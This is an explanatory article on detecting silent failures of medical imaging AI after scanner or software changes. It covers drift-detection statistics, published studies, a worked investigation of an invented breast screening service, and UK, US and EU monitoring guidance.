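The software compares the distribution of earlier images, P_ref, with that of recent ones, P_cur, and raises an alarm when the difference between them, δ, exceeds a threshold, ε. The same rule works for a model's outputs. Guan and colleagues distinguish such changes in a whole batch from anomalies, which are single inputs far from anything in the training data. For example, a new reconstruction kernel changes every scan slightly, while a metal implant may spoil only one scan.

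| Detector | What it reads | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Header rule** | DICOM fields of one study | New processing under an old label |
| **Control chart** | One figure, such as a daily average, over time | A change that leaves this figure the same |
| **Two-sample test on features** | Numbers that a network extracts from two batches of images | A change that these numbers don't capture |
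| **Old-versus-new classifier** | Two batches of images | A subtle change in a small batch |
| **Output test** | The model's scores for two batches | Errors in both directions that cancel out |
| **Distance score** | Features of one image | A wrong answer on a familiar-looking image |
| **Uncertainty score** | The model's confidence in one answer | A confident wrong answer |

### Header rules, pixel fingerprints and control charts

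A header rule compares selected DICOM fields with a list of accepted values. In Grampian, a rule that accepted only version 1.7 of the scanner software would have rejected the first mammogram from version 1.8, long before anyone could have calculated a new recall rate. But such a rule also rejects images from harmless updates, and it can't detect iterative reconstruction when the header still gives the old kernel name, "STANDARD".

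A model may perform very differently on scans with the same recorded settings. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that outlines the prostate on MRI scans from five unfamiliar sites. Two of the sites used the same field strength (1.5 tesla) and the same type of receiver coil. A rule based on coil and field strength would have treated these two sites alike, but the average Dice coefficient was 89.0% at one and 63.1% at the other.

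Some information missing from the header can be recovered from the pixels. Soliman built a fingerprint from four measurements on small patches of tissue: noise, edge sharpness, the ratio of fine to coarse detail, and the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The fingerprint distinguished soft from sharp kernels on patient CT with an AUC of about 0.95. On the phantom, the AUC for distinguishing iterative reconstruction from filtered back projection rose from 0.91 to 0.99 as the iterative setting increased from 30% to 70%.

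An AUC of 0.95 still leaves some doubt about a single scan. If the fingerprint scores form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the old scans catches about 75% of the new ones. The average of 20 scans from the same machine would be much more conclusive than one scan. Soliman used only the phantom to test the harder case, in which the reconstruction method changes but the kernel label doesn't. The fingerprint identifies the reconstruction, but it can't be used to check whether a nodule's measured diameter is correct.

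A control chart can track any of these measurements, just as Mayo Clinic's charts track the number of runs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes simulations of two months of monitoring at 100 images a day. The charts detected a switch from chest X-rays to other radiographs, from adults to children, and from one public chest X-ray collection to another. The first two changes are more drastic than a typical software update, and the third may combine differences in patients and scanners.

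### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number per study, such as the model's score. It uses the same cumulative distributions as score alignment and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|

In the threshold example, where an update raised every score by 0.6, the true gap is about 0.24. For two batches of n studies each, a gap of more than about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. This cut-off is 0.43 with 20 studies per batch, so the test would usually miss the update. It falls to 0.19 with 100 studies per batch, and the test would then usually detect the update.

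Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends the idea to many numbers per image. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, use an approximate version:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features.
2. A fixed function φ transforms the features so that their averages also reflect differences in spread and shape.
3. The software averages the transformed features in each batch and calculates the squared distance between the two averages, ‖mean φ(x) − mean φ(y)‖².
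4. It then mixes the two batches, splits them at random and recalculates the distance. It repeats this step 999 times.

If b of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000. With b = 4, for example, p = 0.005.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it does no better than guessing on images it hasn't seen, it has found no difference. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, because every new batch needs its own classifier.

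*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* combines a classifier with a KS test to monitor a model that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The test found no drift when the X-ray machines came from the usual manufacturer (p = 0.41) and clear drift when the manufacturer changed (p < 0.001). The model's AUC also fell with the change in manufacturer. The test was less sensitive to a switch to emergency department images (p = 0.05).

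### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. The model used in the study detects 14 findings. One detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to image features, another to the model's 14 outputs, and a third combined both.

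COVID-19 arrived partway through the study, which gave the researchers a real change to detect. They compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the two. The combined detector picked up both the start and the end of the first wave, with some delay. The model's average AUC hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have missed the wave.

Performance therefore stayed stable even though the data changed. But the AUC depends on diagnostic labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such labels. An average over 14 findings can also hide changes in individual ones. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the average measures moved by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings changed more.

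A performance audit can also miss a rise in errors if the hospital keeps auditing the same mix of cases. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of scans from an old machine and 20% from a new one, and the hospital audits 90 old-machine scans and 10 new-machine scans each month. The audit's expected error rate is 11%. If the new machine later scans 90% of the patients, the true error rate rises to 19%, but the audit's expected rate stays at 11% unless the quotas change. Kore and colleagues make this point with men and women instead of scanners, and they recommend reselecting the audit cases when a drift alarm goes off.

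The researchers also created artificial changes by adding extra patients of one type to a batch of 4,000 images. The combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in inpatients or in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. An increase in the share of men had to reach 40% to be detected with 4,000 images, and with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1.

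The same batch size of 500 was enough for COVID-19, so the number of images a hospital needs depends on the change it is trying to detect. At Mayo Clinic, the body composition algorithm would process 4,000 studies in about half a week, while the nerve-fibre algorithm, which runs 29 times a week, would take more than two and a half years.

None of these experiments involved a scanner change. Kore and colleagues kept only images from the ten most common machines, which had taken about 98% of the X-rays. This made the data more uniform but removed the rare and newly installed machines that a hospital would most want to monitor.

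### Identifying the type of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues did test changes in scanners. They found that output tests detect changes in how common a disease is better than feature tests do, while feature tests are better at detecting changes in the images. Their method uses this difference to identify the type of shift:

1. It applies KS tests to the model's outputs and MMD to image features, with a stricter significance limit to allow for the number of tests. If neither finds a difference, it stops.
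2. It uses the outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the new batch.
3. It resamples the old, labelled images until the disease is equally common in them.
4. It compares the features again. If they no longer differ, it reports a prevalence shift.
5. If they still differ, it compares the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling but now match, it reports a mixed shift. Otherwise it reports a covariate shift, meaning a change in the images only.

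The features come from a network trained on unlabeled everyday photographs. In some tests, they worked better than features from a network trained on the same kind of medical image.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays from two scanners in Spain, mammograms from six scanners in the United States, and retinal photographs from the United States, India and France. They created each shift by changing the mix of scanners, collections or patients in the test batch. The accuracy figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024).

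| Change | Test images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence only** | 500 | 85% |
| **Acquisition only** | 500 (mammography: 250 exams) | 89% |
| **Both, chest X-rays** | 1,000 | 77% |
| **Both, mammograms** | 1,000 | 79% |
| **Both, retinal photographs** | 1,000 | 100% |

The later version gives 91% for prevalence shifts. The perfect score for retinal photographs is less impressive given that the collections come from different countries and range from high-quality camera images to phone pictures. The prevalence changes were also large. In the chest X-rays, for example, the share with pneumonia rose from 4% to at least 15%, a jump that a screening programme would rarely see.

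The method classifies both a new scanner and a change in the share of women as covariate shifts, so a hospital would have to check the scanner and patient fields to tell them apart.

A scanner change can also look like a mixed shift. In the threshold example, the 0.6 rise in scores increases the average as much as a 24-percentage-point rise in cancer prevalence would. If the method estimated that rise in prevalence and resampled the old cases to match, the gap between the two score distributions would shrink from 0.24 to about 0.11. With 100 studies per batch, the KS test would probably no longer detect a difference. If the features still differed, the method would report that both the images and the prevalence had changed, although only the scanner software had.

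### When a detected change affects the answers

Roschewitz and colleagues found that with 250 mammography exams, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. They count undetected changes as misses, but a hospital that cares mainly about wrong answers might be less concerned, because a change that doesn't affect the scores may be harmless. The hospital can't be sure that the scores are unaffected, though, because individual scores can rise and fall while their overall distribution stays the same.

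Badea and colleagues tested directly whether alarms correspond to harm. A classifier's last layer calculates weighted sums of the image features. If a score is 2a + 0b, for instance, changing feature b doesn't affect it. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models only in directions that don't affect the scores. The feature test raised an alarm for all six alterations even though every answer stayed the same, while the output test raised none.

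The researchers also made 30 changes to the images themselves, such as altering brightness, blur, noise and rotation. Feature tests raised an alarm in 97% of cases and output tests in 52%. The researchers measured the damage to the model's predictions as the change in Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome (1 or 0). The shift in the model's average probabilities predicted this change with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average change. The feature signals did no better than the baseline.

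The ranking reversed for losses in AUC and in F1, which measures the yes-or-no answers at a fixed threshold. MMD on features predicted both best, while the shift in average probabilities did worse than the baseline. Output scores are therefore not a better guide to wrong answers in general, and a hospital should validate its monitor on the kind of error it wants to prevent. The output signal did well with the Brier score partly because both are calculated from the same probabilities.

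The two models had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the study's minimum of 0.75, and the image changes were artificial. In a second experiment with two models that exceeded 0.75, the feature test again raised alarms when no answer had changed. It also missed all six shifts that the researchers deliberately made to the outputs, while the output test caught all four of the larger ones.

### Scores for single images

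Batch tests can't tell a radiologist which patient has a wrong result. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, addressed this problem for a model that outlines lung damage on CT. They measure how far a new scan's features are from those of the training scans, using the Mahalanobis distance:

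D = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features, μ is their average in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A scan that is 2 above average on both gets a distance of about 4. A scan that is 2 above average on one and 2 below on the other gets a distance of 80, because that combination is very unusual.

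The method takes features from the middle of the outlining network, calculates a distance for each block of the scan, and averages the distances. It flags a scan if this average is higher than that of 95% of the training scans. González and colleagues compared the method with other scores on 70 scans from two unfamiliar collections.

| Score | AUC for recognizing unfamiliar scans | Unfamiliar scans accepted |
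|---|---|---|
| **Mahalanobis distance** | 0.96 | 4% |
| **Disagreement when parts of the network are switched off at random** | 0.75 | 79% |
| **Disagreement between flipped copies of the scan** | 0.74 | 77% |
| **Softmax confidence** | 0.61 | 84% |
| **Energy score, calculated from the raw class scores** | 0.31 | 90% |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tended to rate unfamiliar scans as more familiar than ordinary ones.

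These figures measure how well each score identifies scans from a different collection, which is easier than identifying a wrong outline. The average slice spacing was 4.8 mm in the training collection but 8 mm and 1 mm in the two others, so a rule that checks slice spacing in the file header might also have caught many of the unfamiliar scans. The distance score flagged the badly outlined scans from those two collections, but it also flagged scans that the model outlined well. It missed errors on familiar scans, for example when a lesion was very small.

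The method was also less effective when the researchers added artefacts such as blur and noise to familiar scans. Its AUC was 0.83, and it accepted 45% of the altered scans. Many of the bad outlines it missed came from scans with only mild artefacts, which are probably closer to what a software update would produce.

Uncertainty scores can become less useful just as a model starts to fail. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), mild noise and blur reduced a model's Dice coefficient from 0.764 to 0.517. The AUC for using uncertainty to identify wrong pixels fell from 0.765 to 0.648. Referring uncertain pixels for review removed 45.6% of the errors on clean images but only 7.9% on the mildly altered ones. Much stronger damage reduced the Dice coefficient to 0.186 and left most pixels wrong.

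*Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) describes a newer method that tests how easily a brain tumour outline changes. The method gives a scan's internal features the statistical properties of other training scans. If the outline changes a lot, the case moves up the list for human review.

These methods need access to the model's internals, which a hospital with a commercial product rarely has. Joham and colleagues therefore compared scores that need only the image and the finished outline, along with some stronger methods that need more. For each score, they ranked the scans from lowest to highest predicted risk and calculated the average outline error as they accepted more of them. They then subtracted the result of a perfect ranking, so 0 is ideal. The table shows the results for 86 prostate scans, in hundredths.

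| What the score uses | All sites ranked together | Each site ranked separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Outline transferred to reference scans** | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| **Shape of the outline** | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| **Image features near the outline** | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| **Whole-image features from a neural network** | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| **Whole-image texture measurements** | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Scores that took the outline into account did much better than those that used only the image. Whole-image features mostly captured how a site's scans looked, not whether the outline was right. The average Dice coefficient ranged from 18% to 89% across sites, so a score could do fairly well in the combined ranking by recognizing the difficult sites, even if it couldn't pick out the bad outlines within a site.

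After a scanner change, a detector that recognizes images from the new machine can warn the hospital of the change, but it may not help a radiologist decide which results on those images to distrust. Outline shape is more useful for this, at least for organs with a predictable shape. Joham and colleagues caution that lesions vary much more, so shape may work less well for them.

### Several monitors in a simulated deployment

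In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) combined several detectors in a simulation at two NHS trusts. They ran stored chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products. Luis works for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

The platform checked the images by extracting features with a neural network, reducing them to 27 components and calculating Hotelling's T², which here is a Mahalanobis distance from the average image. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality issues, such as poor positioning, artefacts or implants, but their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85%.

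The number of flagged images depends mostly on how the researchers set the limit. They set it slightly above the 90th percentile for the same X-rays, and a limit set this way would flag a little under 10% of almost any collection. If a new scanner had produced all 898 images, the platform would still have flagged only those that differed most from the rest. Detecting a scanner change would require a limit based on images from before the change.

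The platform monitored the products' answers with risk-adjusted cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts. For each finding, it predicted the probability of a positive answer from the patient's age and sex, then added points if the answer was positive and subtracted points if it was negative. For example, if the expected probability is 10% and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, a positive answer adds ln(2/1.1) = 0.60 points and a negative one subtracts ln(1.1) = 0.10. If the odds do double, the total rises by about 0.03 points per study on average, so it would take roughly 100 studies to reach a limit of 3.

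The charts signalled a change in three findings for one product and one finding for the other. Luis and colleagues set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time and did not correct for the number of charts. A product with 20 findings and charts in both directions would have 40 charts, so about two would signal by chance. The four signals may therefore not reflect real drift.

The platform also tracked how often readers accepted the AI's results. At one trust, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% with each reading session. Without confirmed diagnoses, nobody can tell whether the readers were learning to rely on good results or becoming less critical.

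The study shows that such monitoring can run inside a hospital network, but it included no known scanner change for the platform to detect. The platform also deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the data from the second trust, so they could not analyse that trust's images or AI answers.

### The cost of false alarms

If Mayo Clinic ran one weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate on each of its 17 algorithms, it could expect about 44 false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about one. But it would also raise the KS cut-off for two batches of 100 studies from 0.19 to 0.28, above the true gap of 0.24 in the threshold example, so the test would miss that update much more often.

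Wrong answers are usually rare, so false alarms on single images can create more review work than the errors a detector catches. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 scans, and a detector catches 90 of those errors but also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct ones. Radiologists would have 585 flagged scans to review, 495 of them false alarms. At three minutes each, the 585 reviews would take about 29 hours. If the detector blocked flagged results instead of sending them for review, 495 patients would lose a correct answer.

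How much a false alarm matters also depends on how the hospital responds. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new expert labels, so a false alarm would lead to one unnecessary audit. Badea and colleagues would investigate image acquisition and preprocessing after a feature alarm. They would reserve human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version for alarms from a monitor that targets actual harm.

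## How to investigate a suspected scanner or format change

An investigation may begin with an alarm from a drift detector or a radiologist's complaint that the AI now flags half the list, but neither reveals the cause. Starting with the hospital's existing records saves time, and expert readings can wait until the end because they are slow and expensive.

| Test | Possible result | What the result rules out |
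|---|---|---|
| **1. Count studies at each step** | Every eligible study has a result | Missing results and visible rejections |
| **2. Group by device and software version, and line up the dates** | Only the upgraded device changed, on the day of its upgrade | Most causes that affect the whole hospital |
| **3. Compare headers and decoded pixel ranges** | Both match the files from before the change | Most conversion errors, such as a misread intercept |
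| **4. Replay old studies through the current chain** | They get the same answers as before | A change in how the AI system treats files in the old format |
| **5. Process the same raw data with the old and new scanner software** | The answers agree | The new reconstruction or processing |
| **6. Compare the AI's scores with human readings** | The AI's recall rate rose, but the readers' did not | A large change in case mix |
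| **7. Have experts check a random sample** | They find no errors | An error rate above a limit that depends on the sample size |

The investigator should save the evidence for all seven tests on the first day. Logs expire, and CT scanners usually keep raw data only briefly because the files are large. Without raw data, nobody can reconstruct the same scan both ways.

### Counting the studies

Consider an invented breast screening service with three X-ray units and an AI model that normally recalls 12% of women. Unit C received new software at the start of the month. During that month, 1,000 women had screens that met the model's criteria. The AI server received 900 of these screens and completed 860, and all 860 results came back:

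1,000 eligible = 100 missing + 40 rejected + 860 returned

The 100 screens that never arrived are missing results. The 40 that arrived but did not finish are visible rejections, provided the log records a reason for each. The other 860 returned answers that have not yet been tested. Those answers could all be correct or include many silent failures, and we can't tell which from the counts.

The number of eligible studies has to come from outside the AI system, for example a search of procedure codes like the one at Pennsylvania. The completion rate calculated from the server's log would be 860 out of 900, or 95.6%, although only 86% of eligible women had a result.

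Even an independent search can miss studies, so the investigator should also compare its results with everything the units acquired. Suppose the units acquired another 50 suitable screens under a new procedure code that the search left out. The count of eligible studies would still be 1,000, but 150 results would actually be missing.

*Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a review of AI for heart attacks and related conditions, recommends that studies report technical failures and the share of examinations that the AI could not analyse. A hospital could include both in its monthly figures.

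### Devices, dates and files

Grouping the same 1,000 screens by X-ray unit makes the pattern much clearer.

| | Unit A, old software | Unit B, old software | Unit C, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eligible** | 350 | 350 | 300 |
| **Received by the server** | 348 | 349 | 203 |
| **Completed** | 346 | 345 | 169 |
| **Missing results** | 2 | 1 | 97 |
| **Visible rejections** | 2 | 4 | 34 |
| **Recalled by the AI** | 42 (12%) | 41 (12%) | 51 (30%) |

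Unit C performed 30% of the eligible screens but accounted for nearly all the missing results and most of the rejections. The AI's recall rate rose modestly across the service, from 12% to 15.6% (134 of 860 women), but it rose much more on Unit C.

To connect the rise with the upgrade, the investigator needs exact dates. UK regulations require hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) lists the required contents, which include the current version and the year the hospital installed it. A year is too coarse, and the inventory covers the AI software rather than the scanner's. A useful change log would also give the day of every scanner upgrade, new protocol, and change to the archive or router.

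The next step is to compare Unit C's files from before and after the upgrade. Suppose technologists used a new preset for 97 women, and its series description doesn't match the routing rule. Another 34 studies came from a workstation that now exports images with a compression the AI's decoder doesn't support. These two problems would explain all of Unit C's losses, and a technician could fix both without knowing anything about cancer detection.

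The headers of the remaining 169 studies differ from the old ones only in the software version, so the pixels need checking as well. In a 2024 webinar described by the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), Matheus Ferreira of the healthcare company Dasa presented a suitable dashboard for an MRI denoising model. It tracks the mean, median and standard deviation of input pixel values over time, along with each machine's manufacturer and type.

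The investigator should take these figures from the array that enters the model, not from a viewer. Matching figures make a wrong intercept or inverted greys unlikely, but they don't rule out a problem with the new scanner software. Sharpening, for example, can alter every edge in an image and leave its mean almost unchanged.

### Replay and paired images

Replay can show whether the AI system itself has changed. The investigator reruns perhaps 50 of Unit C's screens from before the upgrade through the router, the preprocessing and the model. If a screen that scored 0.21 in March now scores 0.34, someone must have changed the model, a software library or a setting, because the image file is the same.

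The stored files should be copies of what the model's software originally received, because the archived versions may differ.

If all 50 scores match, the system still processes old files as it did before. But it may mishandle new ones, for example if the decoder reads the old compression correctly but distorts the new one. Replaying old files is therefore no substitute for comparing headers and decoded pixels.

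To test the scanner software, the service needs the same women's images processed with both versions. Suppose the manufacturer processes the raw images of 60 women with the old and the new software. The model recalls seven women on the old version and 18 on the new one, including the same seven. Eleven results changed from negative to positive and none changed the other way. If the direction of each change were random, all 11 would go the same way about once in 1,000 times (2 × 0.5¹¹).

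This would establish that the new processing raises the recall rate, but not that the additional recalls are wrong. The new software might show real tumours more clearly, much as the ultrasound update improved two of the three models that Cai and colleagues tested. Diagnoses or expert readings are needed to determine whether the additional recalls are correct.

A new detector is harder to test because it produces its own raw data. A phantom of known density can show whether the new machine reads 3 HU too low, which is enough to check a fatty-liver threshold. It is a poor test for a cancer-detection model, because a plastic phantom looks nothing like the model's training images.

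### Why diagnoses come too late

The most direct way to test a cancer model is to check whether it still finds cancers, but this takes a long time. At eight cancers per 1,000 screens, 2,000 screens contain about 16 cancers. Unit C does 300 screens a month, so it would need nearly seven months to reach 2,000.

Even then, the result would be uncertain. If the model found 12 of the 16 cancers, its measured sensitivity would be 75%, down from 90%, but a model whose sensitivity was still 90% would find 12 or fewer about 7% of the time. Cancers that both the AI and the human readers miss take even longer to appear, because the women may not be diagnosed until the next screening round.

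The recall rate reacts much sooner. Among 100 screens with a normal rate of 12%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so an alarm limit three standard errors above normal would be about 22 recalls. If the true rate has risen to 30%, the first 100 screens have about a 97% chance of reaching that limit. Unit C would complete 100 screens in less than three weeks, even with the missing and rejected ones.

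A fall takes longer to detect. If the alarm limit is three standard errors below the normal rate, it takes about 200 screens to have a roughly 80% chance of detecting a drop from 12% to 4%.

A changed recall rate doesn't prove that the AI's answers are wrong, so the next step is to compare its recall rate with that of the human readers of the same screens. If they recalled about 5% of Unit C's women both before and after the upgrade, a surge in cancer is unlikely to explain the AI's extra recalls. This evidence is weak at first, because 5% of 169 women is only about eight recalls.

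The readers must also decide before they see the AI's answer. If they tend to follow its marks, their recall rate will rise with the AI's, and a scanner effect will look like a change in the patients.

### What a random sample can find

Cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree are a good place to look for errors. In the SIIM webinar, Walter Wiggins of Greensboro Radiology described using language software to compare the AI's prediction with the radiologist's report and send disagreements to a team for a decision. This uses expert time efficiently, but it leaves out cases where both were wrong. Reviewing only AI-positive cases leaves a worse gap, because it can't find anything the AI missed.

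Experts therefore also need to read a random sample that includes AI-negative cases, without seeing the AI's answers. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest such a sample for systems that would report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law does not currently allow. The usual discrepancy audits would be impossible because there would be no human report for comparison. The researchers add that waiting for adverse event reports would probably not be enough.

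The sample size determines what a clean audit can rule out. If experts check n random cases and find no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. Thirty clean cases therefore rule out only error rates above about 10%, while 300 rule out rates above about 1%.

Three hundred readings may be enough to audit a common finding, such as fluid around the lungs, but breast screening needs far more. A model with 90% sensitivity misses about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 screens, so detecting even a doubling of that rate would take thousands of readings. A small screening audit can reveal gross faults, such as marks on the wrong breast, but it can't confirm that sensitivity is unchanged.

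A simple random sample would also consist mostly of screens from the unaffected units. Of 100 screens drawn at random from the 860, only about 20 would come from Unit C. It is better to sample each software version separately and weight the results. For example, if experts check all 51 of Unit C's AI-positive screens but only 59 of its 118 AI-negative ones, each miss they find should count twice.

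### Rival causes

A hospital's patient mix and equipment often change at the same time. If Unit C was upgraded in the same week that it moved to a clinic for women with symptoms, more of its patients would have cancer, and both the AI's and the readers' recall rates should rise. Comparing the ages, reasons for referral and previous screens of the women imaged before and after the change would show whether the two groups differ. The paired images would be valid either way.

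A protocol change is harder to separate from a software upgrade, since both alter the images. For instance, technologists may start using a lower dose when an engineer installs new processing. If the paired images from Unit C get the same scores but the recall rate has still risen, the next things to examine are the exposure settings and the technologists' positioning.

The AI may also have changed. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* describes such a case from RSNA 2025, a radiology conference. University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center uses software that estimates calcium in the heart's arteries from lung-screening CT. The vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the system, and the hospital's researchers then ran both versions on the same 110 patients' scans.

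Version 1.4 identified eight of ten patients with a coronary stent, while version 1.3 identified none. But in patients without stents, the mean calcium score was 288.5 with version 1.4 and 452.7 with version 1.3. Eighteen patients moved from moderate to minimal calcium, and one moved from severe to minimal.

Both versions analysed the same scans, so neither the scanner nor the patients can explain the difference. It is less certain which version is more accurate. The researchers concluded that version 1.4 underestimates calcium, and radiologists preferred version 1.3 in most cases, but Carey mentions no comparison with dedicated calcium scans. Someone who looked only at the monthly average would have seen it fall by about a third and might well have blamed a scanner.

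The Royal College of Radiologists gives a second example, in which a hospital updated its software for measuring lung nodules. The old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

If the scanner software and the AI change together, the investigator can run both AI versions on both versions of the images. The recall rates below are invented.

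| | Old image processing | New image processing |
|---|---|---|
| **Old AI version** | 12% | 26% |
| **New AI version** | 15% | 30% |

The AI update alone adds 3 percentage points, and the new image processing alone adds 14. Together they add 18, so 1 point comes from the combination. A service that tested only the top left and bottom right cells would know the total but not how much each change contributed, so it wouldn't know whom to contact.

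### What current guidance requires

The most detailed American guidance is a practice parameter for imaging AI that the American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote with SIIM and approved in May 2026. ACR describes its practice parameters as educational tools rather than legal standards. The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance is for UK hospital departments, while US and EU monitoring rules mainly concern manufacturers.

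| | Before an equipment change | After an equipment change |
|---|---|---|
| **ACR–SIIM parameter** | Test the AI before deployment on local images from varied scanners and protocols | Report regularly on routing, accuracy and drift; have medical physicists assess the effect of the change |
| **Assess-AI** | Collect a baseline of agreement between AI and reports | Compare agreement across equipment, protocols and software versions |
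| **Royal College of Radiologists** | Ask suppliers whether they revalidate the AI for new scanners and image processing | Compare outputs from before and after; recalibrate if necessary |
| **US change control plans** | Specify and validate planned changes to the AI | Carry out those changes as the plan describes |
| **EU device rules** | No specific local test before a scanner change | Manufacturers monitor their products after sale |

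The ACR–SIIM parameter contains no explicit instruction to repeat acceptance testing when a hospital replaces or upgrades a scanner, but it does call for additional staff training after each new version of the AI. A hospital could therefore follow the parameter and still connect a new scanner to an old model without retesting, although that would be hard to reconcile with the physicists' role in assessing hardware changes. European advice in *ESR Essentials* also favours local validation on data that reflect the institution's own imaging protocols, which implies retesting when those protocols change.

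The Royal College of Radiologists is more direct, with an appendix on scanner and AI updates. The appendix uses the Scottish mammography upgrade as an example, but its summary merges two findings. It attributes the recall rate of nearly 50% to the upgrade, when that rate came from a preset threshold that was already far too low on the old software. It also describes the model as being in clinical use, although the researchers ran it on stored images.

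According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, the Assess-AI registry can show whether a change in performance is tied to a specific scanner or new protocol. However, Soliman argues that reports and headers alone can't separate a change in acquisition from a change in case mix.

Soliman is right about changes that don't appear in the header. But the registry collects software versions, so an upgrade that does appear there, like the one in Scotland, should stand out if the AI's agreement with radiologists' reports falls on that date. The stronger objection is that agreement with a report isn't the same as accuracy. Assess-AI uses a language model to extract findings from each report, and ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* acknowledges that such models can make mistakes. The radiologist may also have followed the AI, in which case the two would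 agree even if the AI was wrong.

The registry also covers a limited set of products. The 12 uses ACR listed in May 2026 included bleeding in the brain, collapsed lung and breast density, but not cancer detection on mammograms or lung-nodule detection.

In the US, a change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified updates to its AI without a new submission to the FDA for each one. A hospital that buys a new scanner has not changed the AI, so the manufacturer's plan may not cover the new scanner. For updates that a plan does cover, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to validate and communicate these updates in advance and then implement them exactly as planned. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on what to include in a plan is nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The Cleveland update followed the framework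 for such plans, but the hospital still found a shift that it considered unacceptable.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the whole life of AI devices covers monitoring after deployment. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to finalize it. In Europe, manufacturers have monitoring duties under Medical Device Regulation 2017/745, as Chow and colleagues note. But a manufacturer can't monitor a scanner upgrade it hasn't been told about, so a hospital's upgrade procedure should include notifying the manufacturer.

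### When to stop, restrict or recalibrate

A hospital should protect patients before it has a complete explanation. In the invented service, the problem is confined to Unit C, so staff can keep the AI on Units A and B, read Unit C's screens without it, and log each exclusion. Stopping the AI everywhere is safer if nobody can tell which images are affected, or if the AI's answer determines care without an independent human reading.

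Recalibration is suitable when the model's scores have shifted but it still ranks patients well. The hospital also needs either enough confirmed cancers to set a new threshold or a reliably stable case mix to align the scores. If the ranking has worsened, the hospital should not use the AI on those images until the developer repairs it.

If an AI update caused the problem, the hospital may not be able to restore the old version, even though that is the obvious remedy. In Cleveland, returning to version 1.3 was not automatic, and the researchers were still working with the vendor on what to do. It would help for purchasers to settle in the contract whether they can return to an earlier version.

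*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance when a system should withhold an answer and when a person should take over. The ACR–SIIM parameter adds that practices should decide who has the authority to take an AI tool offline. Otherwise, an engineer may hesitate to switch off a clinical tool while radiologists assume someone else is dealing with the problem.

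The trigger for action should depend on the sample size. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of disagreement between AI and humans rising from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring. With 100 cases in each audit, a difference that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time, compared with about 0.2% with 400 cases in each. A small audit can justify a closer look, but it is weak evidence for a permanent change.

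After a repair, the hospital can run the AI silently on new studies before showing its answers to clinicians again. Yousef and colleagues note that silent deployment can test performance and technical reliability on incoming cases, but not how the answers affect clinicians' decisions.

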